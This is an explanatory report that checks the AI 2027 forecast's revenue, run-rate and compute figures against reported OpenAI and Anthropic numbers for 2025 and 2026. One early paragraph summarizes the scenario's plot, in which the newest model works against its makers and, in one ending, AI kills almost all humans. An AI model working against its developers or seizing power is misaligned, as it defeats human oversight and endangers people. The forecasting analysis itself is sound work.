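# Revenue, valuation and compute spending in the AI 2027 scenario compared with reported figures for 2025 and 2026

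## What AI 2027 is and what its financial figures measure

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story, released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. It follows AI development from mid-2025 to late 2027 and then splits into two alternative endings. In one of them, a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) appears in December 2027. Beside the text, the website has a panel of figures that change as the reader scrolls. Several are in dollars, such as the leading AI company's revenue and its spending on computing. Real companies report the same kinds of figures, so outsiders can check this part of the story over time.

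Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. The nonprofit's *About Us* page also credits FutureSearch, a forecasting company, with independent forecasts for the revenue research. Lifland recalled writing a first draft in early 2024 in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Dean, who worked on the project part-time, forecast chips and computing. He did much of that work early, and the team used its numbers in the story. The tables of chips, costs and revenue are in a supplement, Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*.

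In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads AI development. Its AI agents are impressive but unreliable in mid-2025. By early 2026, in a section titled "Coding Automation", OpenBrain's AI helps its researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster, so they make a week and a half's progress in a week. Humans still do much of the programming. Full automation arrives in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, only faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and a superhuman AI researcher follows in August 2027. Late in 2027, a committee of officials and executives has to decide how to respond to signs that the newest model is working against its makers. In one ending they keep racing, superintelligence arrives in December, and AI kills almost all humans in 2030.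 In the other they slow down and humans stay in control. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are the same in both endings because they come before the story splits.

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (their modal year) for the scenario's events, but did not claim to know that they would happen then. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. The two can differ because a forecaster may think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still place most of the probability on later years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 until February 2025, when the project was already more than a year old. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to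 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

The dollar figures therefore assume fast AI progress. When a reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that OpenBrain could earn $140 billion in 2027, Dean, commenting as romeo, replied that the figure might even be conservative if AI became as capable as in the story, but did not defend it as a median forecast without that condition. If real revenue falls short of the scenario's, the authors' central expectations may still be correct.

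### OpenBrain and its real counterparts

AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out an existing one, and places its rivals 3 to 9 months behind. Co-author Romeo Dean describes OpenBrain's revenue as roughly the highest among OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI business of Google DeepMind. If Google or Meta took the lead, Dean would count only the revenue and costs of its AI work, as if that work were a separate startup. This excludes Google's advertising income and, in principle, the market value of everything else Google owns.

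The essay *Comments on “AI 2027”* treats the $140 billion as a prediction about OpenAI and calls it implausible, partly because OpenAI did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. But the figure is a forecast for whichever company is in the lead, and it should be higher than a forecast for any company named in advance, because the leader could turn out to be a different company. The misreading is partly understandable, since Dean extrapolates from OpenAI's past revenue, and the supplement's breakdown of who will use the world's chips in 2027 assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI is the leader.

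The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares OpenBrain with OpenAI for both revenue and valuation. The choice of company made little difference at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. It matters a good deal in 2026, because Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May, according to Fortune (2026). Comparing OpenBrain with OpenAI alone could now miss the company that best fits the definition.

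Using the maximum still leaves two problems. First, OpenBrain leads in capability, which AI 2027 measures by how much a company's AI speeds up its own research, and romeo concedes that the most capable company may not earn the most. Second, the real race has been closer than the fictional one. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart, whereas Dean had expected OpenBrain to turn a long lead into a large share of the market. When several labs are nearly level, customers can divide the same total spending among them, and the largest company would then earn less than OpenBrain does even if the industry as a whole were on schedule.

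### Revenue and valuation

Annual revenue is the money a company earns over a calendar year. Annualized revenue, or run rate, projects a year's revenue from a short recent period. The software developer Willison (2026) says the usual method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve.

A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue for the year. Suppose a firm earns $100 million in January and its monthly revenue grows by 10% every month. In December it earns $285 million, which makes its run rate twelve times that, or $3.4 billion. The run rate is 60% higher than the firm's revenue for the whole year, which is $2.1 billion because the earlier months were smaller. The firm would earn $3.4 billion the following year if monthly revenue stayed at its December level, and $6.7 billion if it kept growing by 10% a month.

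The hypothetical firm roughly triples its monthly revenue in a year, about the growth Dean projects for OpenBrain, so the scenario should have a similar gap between annual and annualized revenue, and it does. For 2026, the website's panel gives annual revenue of $35 billion, while the AI Futures Project gives an annualized figure of $55 billion. A real company's audited revenue for the year should be compared with the $35 billion figure, and its run rate with the $55 billion figure.

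Companies also have their own formulas for run rate. According to an unnamed source in a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscription income by 12, and adds the results. Usage can vary more from month to month than subscriptions usually do, and every extra dollar of usage sales in those 28 days adds $13 to the run rate.

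Anthropic's annualized revenue in autumn 2026 differed by billions of dollars depending on the measure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of about $17 billion for the three months to September, or $68 billion over four such quarters (own calculation). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gave a run rate of about $81 billion on October 31.

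Valuation is the price that investors in a funding round, or the stock market, put on a whole company. In a funding round, investors buy a small part of the company, and the price of that part implies a price for the whole, so the valuation is not the amount the company has received. A private company's valuation changes only with a new funding round or sale of shares, so it can be months out of date. Valuation also reflects what investors expect the company to earn later, so it can rise much faster than revenue or lag behind it.

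### Spending on chips

Compute spending is what a lab pays in a given period to rent or run the chips it uses. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a year on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Microsoft buys chips and rents them to OpenAI, and Amazon does the same for Anthropic. The purchase is capex for the cloud company and the rent is compute spending for the lab, so adding the two would count the same chips twice. The capex of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, also covers much besides AI. Dean estimates that only $26 billion of Amazon's $78 billion in 2024 capex went to AI servers.

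Dean compares chips of different generations by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing performance of a single Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. Nvidia's later B200 performs 2.5 times as many operations per second, so it counts as 2.5 units. The conversion works better for training models than for running them, because running them depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. The price of a unit falls from $50,000 in 2023 to a projected $20,000 in 2026, so a company can spend less than the scenario projects and still have as many H100-equivalents.

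The remaining measure, capital expenditure, is the easiest to misread. On the website's panel for 2026, the AI Futures Project lists "capital expenditure" of $200 billion for OpenBrain and global AI capex of $1 trillion. According to the small print under both figures, they are the cost of ownership of active compute, meaning what all the chips now in use cost to acquire, regardless of when the owner paid for them. These totals build up over several years, whereas capex ordinarily means yearly spending. Dean's tables allow a rough reconstruction of the $1 trillion figure (own calculation), using the supplement's assumption that chips last about four years.

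| Year | Chips added worldwide, in H100-equivalents | Cost per H100-equivalent | Cost of that year's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | $50,000 | $100 billion |
| 2024 | 5 million | $40,000 | $200 billion |
| 2025 | 11 million | $25,000 | $275 billion |
| 2026 | 25 million | $20,000 | $500 billion |
| Total | 43 million | | $1,075 billion |

The unit costs cover servers and networking but exclude buildings, cooling and power supply. With those included, Dean puts worldwide spending on AI data centers in 2026 alone at $600 billion, which is the figure to compare with a year of reported capex. The story's footnotes also mix cumulative and annual figures. In the forum version of *AI 2027*, one note puts the cost of OpenBrain's data-center network in late 2025 at $100 billion "spent so far", and another puts worldwide data-center spending at $400 billion a year.

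The panel lists OpenBrain's yearly spending separately, as compute costs of $40 billion in 2026. Reports about real labs usually give yearly spending too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The matching figure for OpenBrain is the $40 billion, which puts OpenAI slightly ahead of the scenario. Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion with the $200 billion would wrongly make it look far behind.

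### Why money is in the story

OpenBrain needs chips to train its models and also to run them as researchers. By June 2027, it has 250,000 copies of its model Agent-3 writing and testing code, which uses 6% of its computing power. Another 25% goes to experiments devised by those copies and human researchers. With so much labor available, the supply of chips limits how fast the research can go. A company with less money would have fewer chips, and its AI researchers would wait longer for results.

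Revenue pays for part of a company's compute directly and helps it raise money for the rest. In Dean's forecast, the leading company spends more on compute than it earns through 2025, so investors or cloud partners have to cover the difference, which they are more willing to do when sales are growing. Dean estimates that Anthropic had fewer chips than OpenAI at the end of 2024, reasoning that its lower revenue and fewer users limit its access to capital. Once a company is ahead, its advantage compounds because better models bring in more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the AI researchers make better use of that compute.

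Anthropic's 2026 filings show how much a real lab has committed to spend on compute. Its run rate was $81 billion, and EconoTimes reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. About half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030. Commitments this large make sense only if revenue keeps growing for years or investors keep believing it will.

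The AI Futures Project also regards AI companies' revenues and valuations as decent indicators of AI's real-world value. These indicators are indirect, since revenue also depends on prices, competition and which models a lab chooses to sell. In the scenario, for example, OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house for part of 2027.

AI 2027 calls its forecast through the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, and AI 2027 says that year's events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. The supplement separates firm figures from speculative ones less clearly. Dean describes the forecasts of chip production and ownership as relatively informed and independent of the story. He labels the financial projections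 informed in one place but elsewhere calls them far more conditional on the story's rapid gains in capability, so even the 2026 revenue figures depend on the story more than the chip figures do.

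## How the scenario builds its revenue path

The revenue forecast starts from OpenAI, whose revenue was about $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. Dean extended that growth for three more years, slowing it a little each year.

| Year | Annual revenue | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | |
| 2024 | $4 billion | 4.0 |
| 2025 | $14 billion | 3.5 |
| 2026 | $45 billion | 3.2 |
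| 2027 | $140 billion | 3.1 |

Only the figures for 2025 onward are forecasts. The supplement gives growth as percentage increases, so "211%" for 2027 means that revenue slightly more than triples. Revenue rises 35-fold over the three forecast years.

Growth usually slows more than this as a company gets bigger. OpenAI added $3 billion of revenue in 2024, whereas OpenBrain has to add $95 billion in 2027 to stay on the path. Dean expects the difference to come from AI agents sold as "drop-in remote workers", which a company can give work to much as it would a remote employee, without redesigning its business around them. Most of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 came from a chatbot. Dean expects corporate customers to matter more each year, and a company that would otherwise hire someone can pay far more for an agent than a person pays for a chatbot.

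Those higher prices start to matter in 2027, judging by the supplement's chip forecast. The leading lab uses 33% of its computing power to serve customers in 2024 but only 13% by late 2027, because it puts more chips into research and delays the release of its best models. Dividing each year's revenue by the H100-equivalents that serve customers gives about $48,000 per unit in 2024, $47,000 in 2025, $40,000 in 2026 and $78,000 in 2027 (own calculation). Revenue therefore grows no faster than the lab's capacity to serve customers through 2026, but in 2027 the lab has to earn almost twice as much from each unit as the year before. More efficient models would help, since they do the same work on fewer chips, but customers would also have to value that work much more highly than they did in 2024.

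### Four figures for 2026

The AI 2027 team has given four figures for OpenBrain's revenue in 2026. Dean's table has $45 billion for the year, while the website's panel has $35 billion. Dean also expects a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, enough for the leading company to start building its own data centers. The team later gave an annualized figure of $55 billion. The last two figures are run rates, so they should be larger than the first two, but the $45 billion and $35 billion figures conflict because both are for the full year.

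The panel originally agreed with the table. A copy of the AI Futures Project's page printed on July 27, 2025 shows $45 billion. By July 2026 the AI Futures Project had lowered the figure to $35 billion without changing the panel's six other numbers. The change probably came after October 22, 2025, because around that date the creator of the Manifold prediction-market question *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* reread the scenario to settle what the revenue figure meant and still found $45 billion. The AI Futures Project dated several other additions to the page, but the panel has no note about this change.

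The lower figure fits the authors' run rates better. If a company's run rate grows by a steady percentage from *a* at the start of a year to *b* at the end, its revenue for the year is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The AI Futures Project had predicted a run rate of $18 billion for the end of 2025. Growth from there to $55 billion gives

(55 − 18) / ln(55/18) = 37 / 1.117 ≈ 33,

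or about $33 billion for 2026 (own calculation). That is close to the panel's $35 billion and well short of the table's $45 billion. To earn $45 billion in 2026 from the same starting point, OpenBrain would need a run rate of about $91 billion by December. The $50 billion run rate in Dean's own text implies only $31 billion for the year. Steady growth is an assumption, and a company that grew mostly in the first few months would earn more over the year, but it would take a very large jump early in 2026 to close a gap of $12 billion.

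The table's 2025 figure is also too high. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $6 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling that gives the predicted $18 billion, and a footnote in the AI Futures Project's PDF edition has AI companies' revenues tripling over 2025. On that path OpenAI would earn about $11 billion in 2025 (own calculation), not the table's $14 billion. The table is therefore about 30% too high for 2025 and 35% too high for 2026, or roughly three months ahead of the run rates. The row may mix two measures. Its entries for 2023 and 2024 are actual annual totals, while $14 billion and $45 billion are close to what the run rates would be in October 2025 and October 2026. This is a guess, which the supplement neither confirms nor rules out.

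The revised figure of $35 billion better reflects the scenario's run rates, but AI 2027 gave $45 billion when it was published in April 2025. If the leading lab's revenue for calendar 2026 falls between the two, it will exceed the figure in the current panel but fall short of the original prediction. Manifold's traders are betting on the original figure, which the market's creator defines as revenue from January 1 to December 31.

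Lowering the 2026 figure also makes the 2027 figure harder to reach. Revenue would have to grow 3.1-fold to get from $45 billion to $140 billion, but fourfold from $35 billion, which is faster than in either of the two previous forecast years. A scenario in which AI automates coding in March 2027 could justify that acceleration, but it would not fit the gradual slowdown that Dean described.

### Where $100 billion would come from

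Dean bases the forecast partly on OpenAI's past growth. The supplement also cites FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, which looks for a mix of products that could bring the leading lab to $100 billion in annual recurring revenue (ARR) by mid-2027. ARR is a run rate that ideally counts only income likely to repeat, such as subscriptions. FutureSearch chose the target to match the scenario, so its analysis tests whether the figure is possible without estimating how likely it is.

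The test begins with a base rate, meaning a comparison with how fast similar things have happened before. FutureSearch looked at the companies that grew fastest to $100 billion in revenue and found that the record time had been falling by 40% per decade. In Dean's summary the climb starts at $1 billion. OpenAI reached that level in 2023, so getting to $100 billion in 2027 would take about four years, which would be the fastest ever but on trend. (The version on FutureSearch's site measures from zero, which is a different test, since companies can take years to earn their first billion.)

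A trend in how fast record-setting companies grew is weak evidence about any one company. Very few firms have ever reached $100 billion in annual revenue, so the trend is based on few data points, and each one is the most successful company of its time. A four-year climb to that level would be consistent with history, but the trend doesn't show that the leading AI lab in 2025 was likely to set the next record.

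OpenAI's growth at the time is more direct evidence. FutureSearch put its ARR in early 2025 at about $7 billion, growing at nearly 200% a year. At that rate it would reach about $90 billion by mid-2027 (own calculation). The target is only a little above this extrapolation, which left the question of which products could sustain the growth.

| Source of revenue | ARR in early 2025 | ARR in mid-2027 | Growth |
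|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8 times |
| Enterprise tools that assist workers | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6 times |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125 times |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3 times |

FutureSearch's text gives the total as $99 billion, but the rows add up to $94.5 billion. FutureSearch also considered a fourth source, selling other companies API access to the models to build into their own software, but rejected it as a major source of growth. This source has no row, and some API income may account for the $4.5 billion difference.

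Agents bring in two-thirds of the leading lab's revenue. Without them, its ARR would be about $32 billion in mid-2027, even with consumer and enterprise sales together growing fivefold. FutureSearch says a huge new agent business is the only way to reach $100 billion by that date. It divides the business into five kinds of worker: personal and executive assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers such as analysts and consultants, software engineers, and researchers.

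Dean mentions that FutureSearch looked at the price of each kind of agent. The breakdown on FutureSearch's site lists no prices, only the principle that an agent which replaces a full-time worker can cost a significant fraction of that worker's salary. A footnote in the AI Futures Project's PDF edition of the scenario gives real prices of $200 a month for OpenAI's most expensive plan and $500 a month for Devin, a coding agent. Earning $62.6 billion a year would take 26 million subscriptions at $200 a month, 10 million at $500, or 2.6 million at $2,000, which is still a modest fraction of a full-time salary (own calculation). *Comments on “AI 2027”* puts OpenAI's paying subscribers of all kinds at about 20 million in April 2025, fewer than agents would need at $200 a month.

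Customers will pay something like a salary for an agent only if they can leave it to do the job. The assumption FutureSearch calls critical is that AI keeps improving at recent rates, so that agents can reliably do increasingly complex knowledge work, as they do in the scenario. If someone has to check everything an agent does, it saves much less labor, and its price would be closer to that of the enterprise tools in the row above.

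Even if every part of the breakdown came true, revenue for 2027 would fall short of $140 billion. A company whose revenue triples each year, and whose run rate is $100 billion in the middle of 2027, earns about $105 billion over that year (own calculation). To earn $140 billion, it would need a midyear run rate of about $133 billion. FutureSearch's target is consistent with the scenario's other run rates, because going from $55 billion in December 2026 to $100 billion in June 2027 means growing a little over threefold a year. The annual figures in Dean's table are about a third higher than these run rates imply in every forecast year.

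FutureSearch also made a forecast for OpenAI that did not assume the scenario's progress in AI. Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim* reproduces the revised version, which has a median of $41 billion and a range of $11 billion to $70 billion, apparently for 2027. Although FutureSearch explained how a lab could reach $100 billion in 2027, it did not expect OpenAI to get there, and that figure is well above the top of its range.

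By autumn 2026, FutureSearch had become much more optimistic. It estimated that OpenAI would end the year with a run rate of $63 billion to $68 billion and then grow by 20–25% a quarter through the first half of 2027. This would bring the run rate to $91 billion to $106 billion by mid-2027 (own calculation), very close to the figure FutureSearch had earlier given as an example of an extraordinary case.

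### Objections in 2025

One early objection was that two years of OpenAI's revenue are too few to establish a trend. The rise from $1 billion to $4 billion gives only one growth rate, which cannot show whether growth is slowing or by how much. Dean, under the name romeo, answered that the forecast did not depend on the extrapolation. He thought $100 billion in revenue was plausible given the scenario's AI capabilities, because some subscription businesses are already that large. His favorite example was the Microsoft segment that includes its office software.

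Later data support the extrapolation better than the evidence available in early 2025 did. Epoch AI fitted trends to each company's annualized revenue from the point where it first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's about 10-fold (8 to 12). OpenAI's rate is close to the multiples in Dean's table. No company can grow this fast for long. In 2026 Epoch AI noted that customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models, and that if this revenue tripled every year, it would match the world economy in about six years. But that limit is too far away to rule out another tripling in 2027.

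*Comments on “AI 2027”* criticized the endpoint of the scenario's revenue path, citing OpenAI's own forecast of slower growth. OpenBrain need not be OpenAI, but the forecast is still relevant because a company raising money has little reason to understate its prospects. OpenAI's later forecasts also showed much slower growth than the scenario. In February 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI projected revenue of more than $280 billion for 2030. Reaching that from a run rate of $20 billion at the end of 2025 would require growth of about 80% a year (own calculation), whereas the scenario's revenue more than triples each year.

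The critic also checked FutureSearch's work against the only period that had already passed. FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying subscribers for April 2025, and the actual number was 20 million. Its case for fast consumer growth relied on a rise in unpaid users from December 2024 to February 2025, but traffic had since declined. This error has little direct effect on FutureSearch's total for 2027, because consumers account for only 15% of it. Cutting consumer revenue by a quarter, in line with the subscriber figures, would lower the total by less than $4 billion (own calculation). The critic worried that someone who overestimates growth where it can be checked will probably overestimate it elsewhere too. That is a fair reason for caution about the revenue estimate for agents, because there was almost no sales record to check it against.

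The critic also questioned how a lab would pay for its research. By the essay's estimate, OpenAI spent about $3 billion of its $4 billion in 2024 revenue on running its models, hosting, marketing and salaries outside research, and owed Microsoft another 20% of revenue, which left about $0.2 billion for research. In the same proportions, revenue of $140 billion would leave about $8 billion (own calculation), while the essay projects that a leading lab would have to spend $70 billion on research in 2027. Investors would have to cover the rest, and the critic doubted that they would put so much into a company that had never made a profit. Without their money, the lab could not develop the agents that are supposed to earn the forecast revenue.

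Another commenter replied that the cost of running a model is much less fixed than the critic assumed, because better training can halve it and even the lab may not know in advance how far it will fall. The critic accepted that current costs were a poor guide to later ones if AI progress slowed, but still thought OpenAI would probably go bankrupt in that case. Neither showed whether investors would fund a lab whose revenue was growing as fast as OpenBrain's, which is the case that matters for the revenue path.

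Dean's main defense was that the forecast is conditional on the scenario's AI capabilities, but the critic found $140 billion implausible even with those capabilities. They disagreed about how quickly better AI turns into sales.

*Comments on "AI 2027"* argues that FutureSearch implicitly assumes OpenAI will have a near-monopoly on agents, as it had on consumer subscriptions, although OpenAI had no great technical advantage in 2025. romeo thought a monopoly was unnecessary, given OpenBrain's lead over its rivals. The critic pointed out that large software contracts often take longer to sign than the 3 to 9 months this lead lasts, so rivals could catch up before OpenBrain closed its deals. The managers who choose the software may also never use it, and may care more about making a safe choice than getting the best product.

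This objection is stronger than the comparison with OpenAI's own forecast because it applies even if the scenario is right about the technology. But it does not apply equally to all five kinds of agent. A company that wants to replace its customer service department has to negotiate a contract, connect the agent to its records and decide what to do with its staff, while a programmer can start paying for a coding agent immediately and cancel a month later. The path to $140 billion would be easier to believe if most of the early revenue came from products that people can buy this easily.

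## Reported OpenAI and Anthropic revenue against the scenario

Coding agents are products of this kind, and one of them, Claude Code, helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI in revenue in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's run rate was less than half of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but it grew as businesses adopted Claude Code and reached $81 billion on October 31, 2026. OpenBrain's run rate on that date would be about $46 billion.

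The AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain's run rate only for the end of 2025 ($18 billion) and the end of 2026 ($55 billion). The table's OpenBrain figures for the dates in between are based on constant growth of almost 10% a month (own calculation). A blank cell means that no figure was reported for that date.

| Date or period | Measure | OpenBrain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Annual revenue | $14 billion | about $13 billion | nearly $4.6 billion |
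| End of December 2025 | Run rate | $18 billion | $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| Early to mid-April 2026 | Run rate | $24 billion | about $25 billion | over $30 billion |
| May 2026 | Run rate | $27 billion | | $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | Run rate | $35 billion | | $65 billion |
| Mid-August 2026 | Run rate | $36 billion | $40 billion | |
| End of September 2026 | Run rate | $42 billion | almost $50 billion | about $71 billion |
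| End of October 2026 | Run rate | $46 billion | | $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | Run rate | $50 billion | about $50 billion | |
| 2026 | Annual revenue | $45 billion at publication, $35 billion now | about $35 billion (own estimate) | about $53 billion (own estimate) |

### The change of leader

For 2025 the comparison uses OpenAI, which was clearly ahead of Anthropic. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue for the year at about $13 billion, 7% below the $14 billion in Dean's table, while its December run rate was 11% above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's own run rates imply revenue of only $11 billion for 2025, and by that comparison OpenAI was ahead of the scenario on both revenue and run rate. The revenue figure can be confused with OpenAI's run rate in August 2025, which was also $13 billion according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

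*Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, about a third of OpenAI's. But Anthropic was growing much faster. Its run rate, which Willison compiled from the company's announcements, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion on April 6 and $47 billion in May. OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion in mid-April, when Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just passed it despite having far fewer users.

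Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter. Its first-quarter revenue was $4.73 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which was still less than OpenAI's. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.5 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story. Revenue at both companies grew by nearly half in the third quarter. OpenAI reached $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and Anthropic reached $17 billion.

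Anthropic is therefore the company to compare with OpenBrain from April 2026 on. Anthropic's run rate on October 31 was 77% above the scenario's path (own calculation). Using OpenAI instead would suggest that revenue was on schedule, because EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts OpenAI almost exactly where OpenBrain would be with steady growth.

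The change in leader also makes the leader's growth rate a misleading guide to either company's growth. The highest run rate rose fourfold, from OpenAI's $20 billion in December 2025 to Anthropic's $81 billion ten months later. Anthropic grew ninefold over those months, and OpenAI grew 2.5-fold between December and the end of September.

Dean's extrapolation worked fairly well for OpenAI, but it did not account for the possibility that a rival with at most a quarter of OpenAI's sales would grow several times faster.

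The way Anthropic grew also helps to answer one of the objections from 2025, that large companies take too long to sign software contracts. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. A customer that pays by usage can increase its spending without negotiating a new contract.

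Ehsan points out that the same customer can also cut its spending quickly. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share was lower in the third quarter, at 21%, but losing one of them could still visibly reduce the company's run rate.

### Revenue for calendar 2026

Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public produced much better data than the earlier announcements and leaks, because a company has to register such a sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose its accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. Nolan (2026) reported the total of $16.3 billion in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and it matches the first two quarters. Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment on November 2 and its October run rate in a second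 amendment on November 10.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter and 1,127% more than the $1.382 billion of a year earlier (the yearly percentage is this report's calculation). Its revenue for the nine months to September 30 was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes.

After the third quarter, Anthropic needed another $1.8 billion to pass the $35 billion in the scenario's current panel, and $11.8 billion, or 70% of that quarter's revenue, to pass the original $45 billion. If sales stayed at their October run rate of $81 billion a year, or about $6.75 billion a month, Anthropic passed $35 billion in the second week of October and $45 billion around November 23 (own calculation).

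The total for the year depends on the fourth quarter (own calculation).

| Assumption about the fourth quarter | Fourth-quarter revenue | Revenue for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the third quarter | $17.0 billion | $50 billion |
| October's level continues | $20.3 billion | $53 billion |
| Run rate climbs evenly to $100 billion in December | $22.6 billion | $56 billion |
| 47% growth, as in the third quarter | $24.9 billion | $58 billion |

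All four cases exceed $45 billion. In the second, the most cautious case that accounts for October, Anthropic is 19% above the original figure and 53% above the revised one.

A rougher estimate puts OpenAI's revenue for the year at about $35 billion (own calculation), very close to the scenario's revised figure and about $10 billion below the original. OpenAI's run rate rose from $20 billion at the start of the year to about $25 billion in mid-April, which suggests about $5.6 billion in first-quarter revenue. The estimate adds the reported $6.7 billion and $10 billion for the second and third quarters, and $12.5 billion for the fourth, assuming a steady $50 billion run rate.

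### Sales through cloud partners

OpenAI and Anthropic record some of their sales differently. Both sell access to their models through cloud companies, which bill the customer and keep part of the money. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives an example from the accounting professor Francine McKenna. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called the gross method. OpenAI records only its own share of certain such sales, which is called the net method. US accounting rules allow both, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

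In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion. On October 8 the reported figure fell to almost $50 billion, although OpenAI's business had not shrunk. According to Mills, the $70 billion was an attempt to recalculate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors had wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's. A person familiar with the matter gave Reuters the same explanation. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, instead attributes the earlier figure to a simple miscalculation. The first explanation is more convincing because two outlets report it from their own sources, and because it explains why the earlier figure was too high rather than too low.

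The net method suits the comparison with AI 2027 better because Dean based OpenBrain's revenue on OpenAI's, so Anthropic's figures need to be reduced. A Reuters analysis cited by KSL found that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. Deducting 8% from the total would lower its October run rate from $81 billion to about $75 billion and its estimated 2026 revenue from $53 billion to $49 billion (own calculation). Even the lowest of the four cases above would be $46 billion. If every sale went through a partner, the estimate would fall to about $45 billion, so the accounting could bring Anthropic down to the original figure only in an extreme case, and even then not close to $35 billion.

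The choice of method matters more for the comparison between the two companies. On the gross method, Anthropic's run rate in September was about $71 billion, almost the same as the nearly $70 billion that OpenAI had calculated for itself. After subtracting the partners' cut, Anthropic's would be about $65 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion (own calculation). The method matters just as much for comparing OpenAI with the scenario's path, since OpenAI is close to the path at $50 billion and far above it at $70 billion.

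The gross figure of $70 billion is hard to reconcile with what is known about Anthropic's fees. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, a gap of $20 billion would require $125 billion a year in sales through them, more than OpenAI's entire revenue by either method (own calculation). The partners must therefore keep a much larger share of each sale, or OpenAI must leave some sales out completely. KSL reports that OpenAI leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon's and Google's clouds, which supports the second explanation, but Mills says OpenAI counts its share of them. OpenAI also had a reason to present a high number because it was preparing to sell shares and Anthropic had overtaken it. The gross figure is probably best treated as an upper estimate until OpenAI publishes its own accounts.

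### Run rates and early press reports

The companies' formulas for run rate differ too, but for most months the difference between gross and net accounting can be much larger. Anthropic's formula for usage sales covers 364 days. A company that multiplies a calendar month by 12 covers 372 days if the month has 31 days and 336 if it is February. With constant daily sales, its result would be 2% higher than Anthropic's in October and 8% lower in February (own calculation). Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which also reported OpenAI's $40 billion in August, warned that the two companies might not measure revenue in the same way.

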